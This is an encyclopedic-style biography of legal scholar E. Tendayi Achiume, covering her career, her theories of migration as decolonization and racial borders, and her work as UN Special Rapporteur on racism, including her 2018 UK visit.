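# E. Tendayi Achiume: legal scholar and UN Special Rapporteur on racism

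## Education, legal practice and academic career

E. Tendayi Achiume is a Zambian-born scholar of international law who writes about migration, refugees, racism and the legal legacy of colonialism. She is Professor of Law at Stanford Law School. From November 2017 to November 2022 she was the United Nations Special Rapporteur on contemporary forms of racism, an unpaid independent expert whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints to investigate and report on it. She was the first woman to hold the post, which was created in 1993.

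She has two fairly separate readerships. Lawyers and political theorists know her for arguing that people from former colonies have a claim to enter the countries that colonised them. People who work on human rights and technology mostly know her UN reports on race and digital systems. According to her Stanford Law School faculty page, a count by Willey and Knapp published in 2026 put her among the 50 most cited legal scholars of 2025.

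### Atlantic College and Yale

Achiume's father was a lawyer, but she intended to become a physicist or an engineer when she went to Atlantic College, an international sixth-form college in Wales. She chose her higher-level subjects to match, and also took a standard-level course in political thought, where she read Hobbes, Locke and Machiavelli. In *Tendayi Achiume*, a UWC Atlantic alumni profile, she calls that course the window she "then scrambled through" to reach her eventual subject. She told Daley (2017), in *UCLA law school assistant professor appointed to UN Human Rights Council*, that living there among people from all over the world showed her how connected their problems were.

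At Yale, Achiume planned to spend one year on the humanities and social sciences and then return to natural science. She changed her mind because of an undergraduate seminar on law and international development taught by Bernadette Atuahene, then a third-year law student and now a law professor. The seminar left Achiume "interested in law as a tool for social change", as she put it in The EDU Ledger's *Emerging Scholar Profile*.

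Achiume earned a BA in Ethics, Politics and Economics in May 2005 and a JD, the American professional law degree, from Yale Law School in June 2008, according to her *C.V.* (Achiume, 2025). She also earned a graduate certificate in development studies and managed submissions for the *Yale Journal of International Law*.

Her interest in refugees dates from these years. As a Fox International Fellow at the University of Cape Town, she studied how well refugee protection worked in South Africa, according to Jadaliyya's *Tendayi Achiume*, an early author biography. Then, in Yale's Lowenstein Clinic, where law students do supervised human rights work, she and a fellow student, Bidish Sarma, researched the situation of Zimbabweans in South Africa for *Neighbors In Need*, a 2008 report by the advocacy group Human Rights Watch. Its main author, Gerry Simpson, thanked them for "exceptional research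 support" in the report's closing section, *Acknowledgments*.

### Who counts as a refugee

That report deals with the legal problem that Achiume soon encountered in practice and that started her academic career.

The governing treaty is the 1951 Refugee Convention. Under its first article, which the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) reproduces in *The 1951 Refugee Convention*, a refugee must be outside their country of nationality or, if stateless, outside the country where they used to live. They must have a "well-founded fear of being persecuted" because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. They must also be unable or, because of that fear, unwilling to rely on their own country's protection. Someone who meets these conditions gains rights, the most important being non-refoulement, which bars states from sending them back to a place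 where they face serious threats to their life or freedom.

The test depends on why someone is in danger as well as how much danger they are in. Persecution generally means serious harm that a government causes, or that it cannot or will not prevent. A person who will go hungry because the economy has collapsed may be in as much danger as a dissident, but the definition does not cover them unless the hunger traces back to one of the five listed reasons.

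In 2008, the official estimate of inflation in Zimbabwe was 100,000 percent, unemployment was around 80 percent, and probably between 1 and 1.5 million Zimbabweans were living in South Africa. Human Rights Watch and its local partners interviewed 99 of them, concentrating on two groups.

The first group had lost homes or businesses in 2005, when the government demolished poor urban districts in a campaign that affected about 700,000 people. Human Rights Watch argued that these people met the definition. It said that the loss of shelter and livelihood was severe enough to count as persecution, and that this persecution was based on political opinion because the government had targeted those districts for what it saw as their residents' support for the opposition.

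The second group could no longer support themselves, because they could not find work or inflation had made their wages worthless. Human Rights Watch had to make a different argument for them. It said they had not left voluntarily, so South Africa should use its ordinary immigration law to give them temporary permits with a right to work.

South African officials tended to describe both groups as economic migrants. Zimbabweans lodged 44,423 asylum claims between 2005 and 2007, while the government recognised 241 Zimbabweans as refugees between 2004 and 2006. These figures don't show that the narrow definition caused the gap. They cover different periods, and many people applied only because an asylum claim was their one route to legal work. The system was also overloaded, and bad administration caused much of the harm. At the end of 2007, 105,000 cases of all nationalities lodged since August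 2005 were still undecided.

According to Human Rights Watch (2008), the research had some effect. The organisation credited the report and its own lobbying with pressing South Africa to open a new refugee office on the border. It also reported that UNHCR had come to accept the evicted Zimbabweans as refugees and agree that Zimbabweans in South Africa deserved temporary protection.

### Johannesburg

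Achiume moved to South Africa straight after law school. From July 2008 to July 2009 she clerked for Deputy Chief Justice Dikgang Moseneke and Justice Yvonne Mokgoro at the Constitutional Court, the country's highest court on constitutional questions. In September 2009 she joined Lawyers for Human Rights, a Johannesburg organisation, as a staff attorney on a Bernstein International Human Rights Fellowship. She worked in its refugee and migrant rights project for a year, giving legal help directly to refugees and asylum seekers.

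Her clients could in principle use a wider definition of a refugee than the one in the 1951 Convention. South Africa is also a party to the African refugee treaty of 1969, which protects people fleeing foreign aggression, occupation or domination, or events that seriously disturb public order. That treaty does not list poverty either, so a lawyer would have to argue that an economic collapse had seriously disturbed public order.

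The year changed her view of what law does. In Stanford Law School's *Reimagining International Law to Combat Racism and Exclusion*, she recalled finding it "rigid and disconnected" from the lives of people fleeing hardship, and coming to see legal frameworks as "actually part of the problem". She told UWC Atlantic that law "was structuring the harm that I was interested in fighting against".

Achiume argues that sorting refugees from other migrants is itself harmful, because the state may arrest, deport and bar from working anyone who doesn't qualify as a refugee. This goes further than saying that refugee law has gaps, which a broader definition or a new permit could fill. The Zimbabwean case supports her argument. South Africa deported an estimated 200,000 Zimbabweans in 2007, and most of them returned within days or weeks, with no more right to be there than before. But the same facts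 could also support a milder conclusion, because the existing definition, properly applied, would have protected a great many of the evicted, and competent officials would have helped almost everyone.

Achiume gave both of these accounts more than a decade later, when her theories were already in print, so they are better evidence of how she now sees that year than of what she thought in 2010. Her description of her career suggests a slower change. She told Stanford Law School that she entered academia to "squeeze the full potential" out of frameworks that she presumed were committed to solving injustices. She came to think later that international law needed remaking.

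She also left because the work was emotionally devastating and because she had come to think that research would let her reflect and to campaign on a larger scale.

### UCLA

Achiume was a litigation associate at the corporate law firm Sullivan & Cromwell in New York from October 2010 to June 2011. She then moved to the UCLA School of Law as its second Binder Clinical Teaching Fellow. "I had questions I couldn't answer in practice," she told Monsanto (2023) in *UCLA Law professor E. Tendayi Achiume honored with MacArthur Fellowship*, and the teaching fellowship was her "bridge to legal academia".

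Achiume taught in the International Human Rights Clinic, where students worked on live legal problems under a lawyer's supervision. Her students litigated before the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights and the UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention. They also worked with a local coalition on a model policy for civilian oversight of the Los Angeles County jails, as UCLA Law (2014) reported when it hired her to its permanent faculty.

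She became an assistant professor in July 2014 and deliberately kept the clinic's local work going. She told The EDU Ledger that on a foreign project there is a "sharp limit" to how well students can understand the society behind the legal problem. In Los Angeles they could work with the people affected. With Dignity and Power Now, a grassroots group that campaigns for prisoners and their families, she co-wrote a report on medical neglect and abuse of women of colour in the county's jails. She later oversaw *Women Beyond Bars* (2018), a report by students and faculty on how women rebuild their lives after prison.

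Achiume was still an untenured assistant professor when the UN appointed her Special Rapporteur in September 2017. She kept teaching throughout the five-year mandate and took groups of students to UN meetings in New York and Geneva.

UCLA also shaped her writing. The colleagues she credits include Devon Carbado and Cheryl Harris, both known for critical race theory, the study of how law creates and maintains racial hierarchy. She also names Aslı Bâli, a scholar of international law, and Hiroshi Motomura, who works on immigration. The wider campus had a community of researchers in Third World Approaches to International Law, which examines international law from the position of formerly colonised countries. Her best-known articles combine these traditions.

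UCLA promoted Achiume to full professor in July 2019. By her account, she was faculty director of the law school's Promise Institute for Human Rights from then until July 2020. In August 2021 she became the first holder of the Alicia Miñana chair in law.

In 2020 she received UCLA's Distinguished Teaching Award and the university's Eby Award for the Art of Teaching. UCLA Law's *Achiume Wins UCLA Distinguished Teaching Award* (2020) reports that the Academic Senate gives the Distinguished Teaching Award across the whole university and that she was one of six professors to receive it that year. Some later accounts, including Stanford Law School's announcement of her appointment there (2024), mistakenly call it a UCLA Law prize.

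### Stanford and the MacArthur Fellowship

Achiume went to Stanford in July 2022 as Leah Kaplan Visiting Professor in Human Rights. She kept her UCLA chair during the two-year visit, then gave it up in July 2024 to join the Stanford faculty permanently. Many online biographies still place her at UCLA, which was accurate until then.

She spent her first year as a Stanford professor, 2024–2025, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, a research centre where visiting scholars have no teaching duties. There she worked on a book, provisionally titled *Corporate Border Imperialism*, about how corporations shape borders and profit from them. She is also an extraordinary professor at the University of Pretoria and is affiliated with migration research centres at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg and at Oxford. She has been an editor of the *American Journal of International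 Law* since 2021.

Her most prominent honour is the MacArthur Fellowship, which she won in October 2023 while visiting Stanford. It pays $800,000 over five years, which recipients can spend as they choose. Candidates cannot apply and must be nominated by others. Achiume did not know that anyone had nominated her, and thought the phone call telling her she had won was a prank.

The foundation makes these grants to people who have shown "exceptional creativity in their work and the promise to do more", according to MacArthur Foundation's *E. Tendayi Achiume* (2023), a short video page. It chose her because her work on racial justice and global migration is "reframing foundational concepts of international law". Judging by the longer citation, MacArthur Foundation's *E. Tendayi Achiume*, the award was mainly for her scholarship. The citation singles out two articles, "Migration as Decolonization"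 (2019) and "Racial Borders" (2022), and describes the UN post as a way she "expanded the reach of her work".

In 2021 the Washington-area chapter of the United Nations Association gave Achiume its Louis B. Sohn Human Rights Award for her international human rights work, which included raising the role of non-governmental organisations. James Silk, who had supervised her clinic research on Zimbabwe at Yale, presented the award. That year she was also one of 112 people the World Economic Forum named to Young Global Leaders, its programme for leaders under 40. In 2023 the Center for Justice and Accountability gave her its Champion of Justice Award, which she describes as a prize for "extraordinary human rights defenders".

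On 16 April 2025 she gave the Grotius Lecture at the annual meeting of the American Society of International Law. Cambridge University Press published the text in February 2026 as *27th Annual Grotius Lecture on International Law* (Achiume, 2026). In it she again discussed Zimbabwe, this time the government's seizure of white-owned farms, which two international tribunals had ruled was racial discrimination. She accepted that parts of the land programme were unlawful, but objected that the tribunals had reasoned as if it did not matter that colonial law had reserved most of the good land for white owners.

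## Her ideas on xenophobia, migration and borders

Achiume's early articles are about how countries treat refugees who have already arrived. In her later ones, she asks whether rich countries have any right to keep poorer migrants out, and how race affects who gets to move. Her later arguments are far more radical, but she keeps one idea from her early work, that rules can do serious harm without anyone intending it.

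### Xenophobia without open prejudice

In May 2008, mobs attacked foreigners across South Africa. The violence killed 62 people, injured over 600 and drove more than 100,000 from their homes, with refugees among the worst affected. In a 2013 post for *Emerging Voices*, a series on the international law blog Opinio Juris, Achiume looked at how UNHCR was responding to xenophobia. The agency had concentrated on getting hate crimes punished and promoting tolerance. She thought both were important but not enough on their own, because neither dealt with poverty and inequality.

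Her 2014 article "Beyond Prejudice" is about structural xenophobic discrimination, her term for harm that foreigners suffer through institutions and rules even where no one acts from open prejudice. According to Stanford Law School's summary, she argues that the law should take account of how a system can shut refugees out of housing and health care, and not only of individual victims of explicit prejudice.

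Suppose, for example, that a South African clinic registers patients by national identity number. The receptionist has no particular feelings about foreigners but turns away everyone who lacks a number. Nearly every citizen has one. An asylum seeker has only a temporary permit, which she may hold for years because of the backlog of undecided claims. She and everyone in her position go untreated. A hate-crime prosecutor would have nobody to charge, and a tolerance campaign would not change the registration system. A different system, a permit that clinics accept, or a faster asylum office would help.

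The clinic's rule alone is indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule disadvantages a group. Achiume's term is broader and also covers how the clinic, the asylum office and the housing market work together. That is probably closer to what refugees experience, but it is harder to use in court. There may be no single body to sue. In a city with too few homes, many poor citizens also lack housing, so a lawyer would have to show how much of the refugee's trouble comes from being foreign rather than poor.

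Achiume then turned to the international arrangements behind these local problems. In *The Fact of Xenophobia and the Fiction of State Sovereignty*, Achiume (2017) pointed out that four Middle Eastern countries were hosting over 4.5 million Syrians while many wealthy European Union states worked to keep Syrians away. The "fiction" in her title is the idea that states are independent units, each free to decide for itself whether to admit refugees. She attacks that idea in her best-known article.

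### The right to exclude

The law allows a state to refuse entry to most noncitizens. Refugee law makes the main exception, and human rights law adds a few more. These exceptions do not cover people who migrate only for a better life. Achiume (2019) notes in *Migration as Decolonization* that a state may therefore exclude every economic migrant, subject only to limits on how it does so.

Philosophers usually defend this power on grounds of self-determination, arguing that a people that governs itself must be able to decide who belongs to it. Liberal nationalists such as David Miller add that a nation is a community with its own history and identity, which it may protect by controlling entry.

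Most critics of harsh border policies ask for more exceptions to that principle, such as for people fleeing climate change, without challenging the principle itself. Achiume calls this "political stranger exceptionalism". The migrant remains an outsider who has to show that she is enough of a victim to deserve admission. Achiume wanted an argument that would also apply to someone like a Zimbabwean who faces no persecution, plans the journey carefully and enters Britain without permission.

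She uses two old labels in a particular sense. The "First World" is the former European colonial powers plus settler countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia. The "Third World" is the territories and peoples that Europeans colonised, mainly between the mid-eighteenth and twentieth centuries. With those definitions, Achiume argues roughly as follows:

1. Colonial rule made colonisers and colonised members of one political association, on unequal terms.
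2. Independence did not end that association. It continues as a "neocolonial empire", in which First World states still benefit at the expense of Third World peoples.
3. People who live under a political power are entitled to an equal say in how others use it.
4. Third World peoples are therefore "co-sovereigns" with the citizens of First World states, which have no more right to exclude them than to exclude their own citizens.
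5. Governments have not made the relationship equal, so individuals may pursue equality themselves by moving. First World states owe them admission and some form of membership.

### The premises and the objections to them

The history is the best-supported part of Achiume's argument. At least 62 million Europeans emigrated to colonial territories between 1800 and the middle of the twentieth century, many in search of a better life. In principle, British law allowed every subject of the Crown to enter any part of the empire, though white Britons benefited most. In Kenya, the colonial and British authorities opened 2.5 million acres to former servicemen, mostly officers, which increased the area of white settlement by a third. Achiume calls such emigrants the original economic migrants.

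The contrast with today's border controls is embarrassing for Europe, but it doesn't show that anyone has a right to enter. A reader could conclude instead that the earlier migration was wrong and nobody should have had such freedom. Achiume therefore needs the claim about a shared political association. She takes it from the philosopher Lea Ypi, who argues that colonialism is wrong because it creates a political association that denies some of its members equal terms.

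Whether that association still exists is much more disputable. Achiume points to the veto powers in the UN Security Council, the distribution of votes in the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and the currency arrangement between France and its former African colonies. She also mentions the Lancaster House Agreement, under which Britain granted Zimbabwe independence with rigid limits on land reform. She accepts that independence was an important victory, and that elites in the former colonies have enriched themselves at their people's expense. She calls neocolonialism "a significant factor" in continued suffering, which is a weaker claim than calling it the main one.

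She also says that her theory is abstract and doesn't depend on any single economic explanation. The theory can therefore survive if one explanation fails, but its abstractness also means that she offers no way to measure how much domination makes two peoples co-sovereign. A sceptic and a supporter could agree about all her examples and still disagree about the conclusion.

The principle that people should have a say in the power they live under comes from the political theorist Arash Abizadeh. Achiume uses it to answer Miller without denying that a political community may control its membership. She argues that the community extends beyond the national border. For the same reason, she distinguishes her argument from the familiar case for open borders, which starts from the equal worth of all human beings and would apply even if there had been no colonies.

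Miller's side still has a good reply. If the problem is that Zambians have too little say over the IMF, the obvious remedy is more votes for Zambia, and it isn't clear why a right to live in London follows. Achiume answers that former colonies tried together to reform the system, especially through their campaign for a New International Economic Order in the 1970s, and failed. She argues that where structural change is not coming, people may do what they can to improve their own position. Achiume presents migration as a second-best option, saying that it is no "silver bullet" and may not even be the most effective remedy.

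Ayelet Shachar and Ran Hirschl have proposed a levy on inherited citizenship in rich countries, with the money going to the children left worst off by the circumstances of their birth. Achiume cites their proposal and offers migration as a different remedy. She does not argue that admission would amount to full reparation for colonialism, and she accepts that a visa or a right to come and go might sometimes be enough without full citizenship.

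The biggest practical weakness concerns people who cannot move. Achiume acknowledges that illness, poverty or a lack of contacts will keep many at home, and says they need something else. She suggests they might hold some rights of First World citizenship where they are, but does not develop the idea. The remedy therefore does least for some of the people with the strongest complaint. It could even hurt them if nurses and teachers are the ones who leave. Achiume recognises this problem when she says that migration may increase a person's self-determination "irrespective of its implications" for that of her country, but she does not solve it.

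She also responds to the concern that too many people would migrate. She cites a Gallup poll in which 31% of sub-Saharan Africans wanted to migrate, compared with 21% of people in the European Union, and studies finding that tougher enforcement on the Mexican border discouraged migrants from returning home. The poll is only partly reassuring, because 31% of adults in a region of about a billion people is well over 100 million, though far more people say they would like to move than try to. More fundamentally, she argues that large numbers may affect how a state meets its obligation but cannot cancel it.

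Some migrants already think this way. The geographer Dominic Pasura interviewed Zimbabweans in Britain, and one recalled telling a hostile stranger that he had come "to take back the money you stole from my country". Another called this migration "reverse colonization". Achiume prefers "decolonization" because, in her view, these migrants are trying to undo an old relationship rather than start a new one. She doesn't claim that such interviews prove her theory, and the moral argument doesn't depend on them.

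Two early published responses to the article were favorable. Chantal Thomas, in *The Struggle Against Empire Continues*, thought it should influence public debate as well as legal scholarship. The reviewer for *Jotwell*, an online law journal, praised it for getting past the usual quarrel over open borders. Neither response was likely to offer the toughest criticism, since law professors write for *Jotwell* to recommend work they like, and Achiume had built on Thomas's earlier work on sovereignty.

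### Who owes admission to whom

Achiume proposes deciding particular cases by how much the destination country benefits from neocolonial empire and how much disadvantage the migrant suffers as a national of her own country.

On Achiume's account, a poor Zambian clearly has a claim to move to Britain, and also has a claim to move to France, which never ruled Zambia. Achiume argues that colonial powers owe something to more than their own former colonies, because First World states run the important international institutions together and share the benefits. A rich Zambian has a weaker claim or none. Achiume's example of a wealthy person in this position is Robert Mugabe, the former president of Zimbabwe, who benefited greatly from the system he denounced.

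Under Achiume's argument, a British citizen normally has no matching right to live in Zimbabwe, because Zimbabwe does not dominate Britain. But she notes that Angolan money has become powerful in Portugal, and accepts that if Angola ever came to dominate Portugal, its former coloniser, poor Portuguese could have a claim to enter Angola.

Achiume does not directly discuss the harder case of a rich European country that had no colonies, such as Switzerland. Her definition of the First World seems to exclude it, and she says that only members of neocolonial empire can make these claims. Yet Switzerland surely benefits from the same economic order as France. Judging by who benefits seems more faithful to her reasoning, since she relies on benefit to connect France with Zambia. If so, her definition is too narrow. She does consider China, which she exempts because the neocolonial order was not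 built to favour it. She adds that China may have separate obligations to people whom its own growing power subordinates.

Achiume has no doubt that the United States benefits, since it has the largest share of votes in the World Bank and in effect chooses the bank's president. She therefore thinks it has no right to exclude Third World migrants. But it raises a different difficulty because it is also a settler state on land that belonged to Indigenous nations. She says the argument may be moot for members of those nations because they already have American citizenship, which Congress extended to American Indians in 1924. She adds that this citizenship has not made them equal.

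If the United States took the land wrongly, Indigenous nations might well ask why its government should be the one to decide who else may settle there. To people living on a reservation, a large new migration could look much like the earlier ones, however just the migrants' claims against Washington. Achiume does not say what part Indigenous nations should have in the decision. Munshi (2022), who thanks Achiume for comments, places the southern border of the United States in the history of settler colonialism and of American domination of the hemisphere. She declines to argue for either a wall or open borders, and asks readers to examine how colonial history made the border seem natural.

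### How neutral rules sort people by race

"Migration as Decolonization" mentions race often, but none of its five steps depends on it. Achiume gave race a larger role over the next three years, when she brought together two fields she had known at UCLA. She wrote "Critical Race Theory Meets Third World Approaches to International Law" (2021) with Devon Carbado and "Race and Empire" (2021) with Aslı Bâli. She thought American immigration scholars had written a lot about race, but mostly within national law, and that most international lawyers had avoided the subject.

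In *Racial Borders*, Achiume (2022) defines racial borders as border regimes that restrict movement and membership unequally by race, making migration a racial privilege. Most of these regimes never mention race. She explains how that came about in the historical chapters.

About 2,000 Indians arrived in Canada in 1906. White Canadians objected, but an open racial ban would have been awkward because Indians were British subjects too. In 1907 Canada proposed to admit free Indians only if they had passports, which the colonial government of India would issue selectively. Officials could then keep people out for lacking a document. Literacy tests served a similar purpose. Mississippi used one from 1890 to stop Black people from voting, and governments in the United States, South Africa and other British dominions adapted it for immigrants. Some of these governments let officials mark the tests,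 so officials could pass white people who couldn't read.

Governments at the time understood the connection. In 1919 Japan proposed that members of the new League of Nations treat one another's nationals equally, regardless of race or nationality. The United States and Australia were among the countries that blocked the proposal. According to Achiume, they objected partly because the clause might give an international body power over immigration.

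Today's visa rules sort people by citizenship. Nationals of some countries can travel without a visa, while nationals of others must first pay a fee, submit documents and wait for a decision. Officials don't need to know an applicant's race to apply these rules, but the two groups of countries differ greatly in racial makeup, so the rules still produce a racial pattern. Achiume has cited Steffen Mau's analysis of visa policies in 193 countries, which found that most countries with Black or Muslim majorities were largely excluded from visa-free travel.

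Nationality law helps preserve the pattern. Most people in Europe get citizenship from their parents, and as of 2018 no European Union country gave it automatically and unconditionally to children born there to foreigners. A population that was mostly white when it restricted immigration therefore tends to pass citizenship to people who are mostly white. Citizenship by place of birth is more open, but Achiume points out that it helps only those whose parents could enter the country. She also cites Rainer Bauböck, who defends citizenship by descent and thinks the injustice lies in inequality between countries, not in how they pass on membership.

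The racial pattern in visa-free travel may simply follow from the distribution of wealth. Rich countries may admit citizens of other rich countries without visas because they expect them to go home. Japanese and Singaporean passports are among the most useful in the world, which suggests that wealth matters a great deal. Achiume can accept this, because she describes white supremacy as one ordering principle among others and thinks that colonialism produced much of the gap in wealth. But the racial pattern alone cannot show how much race influences visa policy.

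Max Andrucki's study of South Africans moving to Britain, which Achiume cites in "Migration as Decolonization", is a better test because it compares people of the same nationality. White South Africans found the move easier than their fellow citizens did, because British immigration law gave privileges to people of British descent. The rule was based on ancestry and did not mention colour. Average national income cannot explain why people with the same passport faced different barriers to entry.

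Achiume also argues that race itself works as a border. Her opening example is the death of 26 Nigerian girls and young women in the Mediterranean in November 2017. Politicians blamed smugglers, and human rights groups blamed European and African governments, but hardly anyone discussed the victims' race. Achiume argues that their deaths were a predictable result of a system that presumes Black people are outsiders, and that their Blackness was a cause. She qualifies this with "significantly, though not wholly". This caution seems right, since poverty, the smugglers and the route also contributed.

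The decolonization argument in the 2019 article and the analysis of racial borders in the 2022 article can apply to different people. A wealthy Zambian executive has little claim to admission under the decolonization argument, but he needs the same visa as any other Zambian, so the analysis of racial borders still applies to him. In Achiume's imagined future where Angola has power over Portugal, a poor white Portuguese person would have a decolonization claim without being a victim of racial borders. The 2019 article is mainly about who is owed admission and why. Most of the 2022 article describes how borders work, and only its last part argues that they are unjust, because they preserve political inequality between racial groups and leave historical wrongs without a remedy.

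Mathilde Cohen, who reviewed "Racial Borders" for *Jotwell*, called its contributions groundbreaking and expected it to inspire work on how borders treat women and men differently. Achiume had said that her account did not cover gender and that such work was urgently needed. She extended the argument of "Racial Borders" to legal doctrine in *Race, Borders, and Jurisdiction*, which examines how rules on jurisdiction reinforce the same exclusions. She had earlier applied it to technology in *Digital Racial Borders* (2021).

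### Corporations and reparations

In her book in progress, *Corporate Border Imperialism*, Achiume treats companies as makers of borders, which they "constitute and manipulate", as Stanford Law School puts it. Companies can exclude people themselves, in addition to their more familiar work selling fences and running detention centres for governments. Many states fine airlines that carry passengers without the right papers, so for many travellers the first person to enforce a visa rule is an airline employee at a check-in desk.

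The project also returns to a problem Achiume left open in 2019, when she admitted that her theory might not be the best account of American power in Central America. The historian Jason Colby has written of "corporate colonialism" there by businesses such as the United Fruit Company. If a company did much of the dominating, an argument about what one state owes another's people will be incomplete.

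She gave a public lecture on corporate borders at University College London in October 2024 and a keynote at the University of Cape Town in May 2025. In her C.V. from that month, Achiume (2025) listed "Corporate Border Imperialism", an article separate from the book, as forthcoming in *Current Legal Problems*, and "Race, Reparations and International Law" as forthcoming in the *American Journal of International Law*.

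Reparations were the other subject Achiume had put aside in 2019, the year she also wrote a UN report on them. Her decolonization argument depends on who is subordinate in present relations of power, whereas a claim for reparations depends on whether a past wrong has been repaired. A person can therefore have one claim without the other. Achiume gives the example of Mugabe, whose wealth and power left him little or no claim to admission as a matter of decolonization, but who might still have had a claim to reparations because he had lived and suffered under colonial rule.

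## The UN racism mandate, 2017–2022, and its turn to digital technology

While Achiume was writing "Migration as Decolonization" and "Racial Borders", she held a UN post that required her to address governments, many of which would reject the conclusions of both articles. The post gave her meetings with ministers and a regular place on the UN's agenda, but no power to compel governments to act.

### The office

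Special Rapporteurs belong to the UN's special procedures, a system of independent experts who each cover one theme or one country. Nolan, Leibl and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Guide to the UN Special Procedures*, counted 46 thematic mandates and 14 country mandates as of June 2025. The UN covers only the experts' expenses, so most keep another job. The UN Human Rights Council's *Manual of Operations of the Special Procedures of the Human Rights Council* (2008) limits them to two three-year terms. It also describes their immunity from prosecution for anything they say or write in the role.

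Special rapporteurs have three main tools. One is the thematic report, which examines a single issue across many countries. The rapporteur collects evidence, usually after a public call for submissions, and presents the report to the Human Rights Council in Geneva or the General Assembly in New York, where governments respond.

A country visit generally lasts one or two weeks and needs an invitation from the government. The expert meets officials as well as people who say the state has mistreated them, gives preliminary findings at the end, and publishes a full report later.

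The third tool is a letter to a government about a particular case or law. In it, the expert summarises the allegations, explains which rights are at stake and asks questions. Governments usually have two months to answer, or 30 days if the matter is urgent. Victims don't have to go through the national courts first, as they do in many international complaints procedures. The expert can also write to countries that have never ratified the relevant treaty, because the authority to do so comes from the Council.

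None of this binds a state. According to Nolan and colleagues' guide for campaigners, Special Rapporteurs have no power of enforcement and can only use expertise, publicity and pressure. Many governments don't reply to the experts' letters. In 2020 the experts sent 681 between them and got replies to 48%, according to UN Human Rights Council figures.

### Appointment and term

The Human Rights Council appointed Achiume on 29 September 2017, at the close of its thirty-sixth session, as UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Adopts 11 Resolutions and a Presidential Statement* (2017) records. She began work on 1 November, according to ACMS's *Wits Research Associate Tendayi Achiume Named to UN Post on Racism, Intolerance* (2017), a notice from the Johannesburg migration centre where she is a research associate. Biographies therefore date her appointment to either September or November.

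The UN Commission on Human Rights (1993), the Council's predecessor, created the post in a resolution of 2 March 1993, though The Wire (2022), an Indian news site, dates it to 1994. The first appointee, Robert Dossou of Benin, resigned within months to become his country's foreign minister. His replacement, Maurice Glélé-Ahanhanzo, could not start until January 1994, and the Commission refined the mandate later that year.

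In his first report, *Implementation of the Programme of Action for the Second Decade*, Glélé-Ahanhanzo (1994) distinguished official racism such as apartheid from indirect forms hidden behind "a proclamation of theoretical equality". Achiume would develop this idea. He also noted that the founding resolution emphasised developed countries and migrant workers. Achiume's interest in borders and neutral-looking rules therefore had some precedent in the mandate.

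She served one full term and most of a second. The Wire reported that she resigned before that term ended, which left the Council with an unexpected vacancy. Her successor, the Indian political scientist and Dalit activist Ashwini K.P., started on 1 November 2022.

### What she reported on

Achiume lists fourteen thematic reports in her C.V. She did not choose all the subjects, because the General Assembly regularly asks whoever holds the post to report on neo-Nazism. Her own choices follow her scholarship fairly closely.

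The first was citizenship and immigration law. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on contemporary forms of racism* (Achiume, 2018), she argued that states often exclude people by race through rules that don't mention it. She cited a UNHCR finding that over 75% of the world's known stateless people belong to minority groups. Her legal basis was the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination (ICERD), the main UN treaty against racism. It defines racial discrimination as a distinction based on race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin that has the "purpose or effect" of impairing people's equal enjoyment of their rights. The word "effect" matters most to Achiume because it makes the definition cover indirect discrimination.

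An obvious objection is that ICERD exempts distinctions between citizens and non-citizens, and immigration law consists largely of such distinctions. Achiume answered that this exception is narrow. She relied on the treaty's monitoring committee, which says that treating non-citizens differently is discriminatory unless it serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate to it.

In February 2021 the International Court of Justice took a narrower view in a case that Qatar had brought against the United Arab Emirates, which had ordered Qataris to leave. A majority declined to follow the committee and held that "national origin" in ICERD does not include a person's current nationality. A state still cannot use nationality as a cover for racial discrimination. But the ruling makes it harder to argue that excluding people by nationality is racial discrimination in itself, which is close to Achiume's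 view.

Her 2018 report to the General Assembly, *Contemporary forms of racism, racial discrimination, xenophobia and related intolerance* (Achiume, 2018), was about nationalist populism. Its main claim is that populists endanger racial equality when they define "the people" as one ethnic or religious group, because minorities then become enemies alongside the elite. One of her examples was Hungary, where Prime Minister Viktor Orbán had portrayed Africans and Muslims as a threat to the nation's culture, though the census had counted only 1,324 people from Africa in a population of just under 10 million. She acknowledged that left-wing populists in Latin America had sometimes improved life for marginalised groups, but warned that some had also been repressive.

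In a 2019 report on resource extraction, Achiume argued that the global trade in minerals, oil and other raw materials still follows colonial patterns, with much of the harm falling on indigenous peoples and people of African descent. In a report on reparations later that year, she challenged a standard defence to claims over slavery and colonialism, that a court must judge an act by the law in force at the time. She argued that this rule does not protect a state where the consequences of the original wrong continue as racial discrimination today. Her argument is persuasive about present discrimination, which is unlawful anyway, but it is less useful for putting a value on the original wrong, because someone would still have to decide how much of today's inequality slavery caused.

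One of her last reports, in October 2022, was on climate and racial justice. She argued that governments cannot resolve the ecological crisis without dealing with systemic racism, because pollution and climate damage fall most heavily on racially marginalised peoples who did little to cause them. The report's UN document number is A/77/549; her C.V. wrongly gives it as A/77/2990.

Achiume also submitted briefs in court and administrative cases, where a decision, unlike her reports, could bind a government. She did so in India in 2019, over the deportation of Rohingya refugees, and in France in 2022, over racial profiling by the police. In 2021 she intervened in a Danish case over a housing law that counts residents of "non-Western" background. The case raised a question she often asked, whether a category that doesn't name a race can still work as one. It had reached the European Court of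 Justice by 2024.

### The visit to the United Kingdom

Achiume's C.V. lists reports on four country missions, to the United Kingdom, Morocco, Qatar and the Netherlands. In April 2018 she named 18 countries that had not yet agreed to a visit, including India, Israel, Japan and South Africa, and none of the 18 is among those four. Brazil and Poland agreed to visits, but she lists no mission report on either. Travel became much harder in 2020, when all the UN's experts together made only 13 visits.

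The British government invited her to visit from 30 April to 11 May 2018. The home secretary, Amber Rudd, had resigned the night before the visit began, during the Windrush scandal. For years officials had wrongly treated long-settled residents as illegal immigrants. Most were from the Caribbean, and many lacked papers to prove their right to live in Britain. Under the "hostile environment" policies, employers, landlords and hospitals had to check immigration status, and people who couldn't prove theirs lost jobs, homes or medical care.

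This closely resembled what Achiume had called structural xenophobic discrimination in 2014, since a landlord who turned away a tenant without a passport might only want to avoid a fine.

In her statement at the end of the visit, she said a policy formally aimed at irregular immigrants had become a hostile environment for ethnic minorities in general, including British citizens. She asked the government to stop using private citizens and public servants as immigration enforcers. She also said the Brexit referendum had left minorities more exposed to abuse and austerity had hurt them disproportionately. But she praised British equality law and the government's Race Disparity Audit, which had published figures on how ethnic groups fared in public services.

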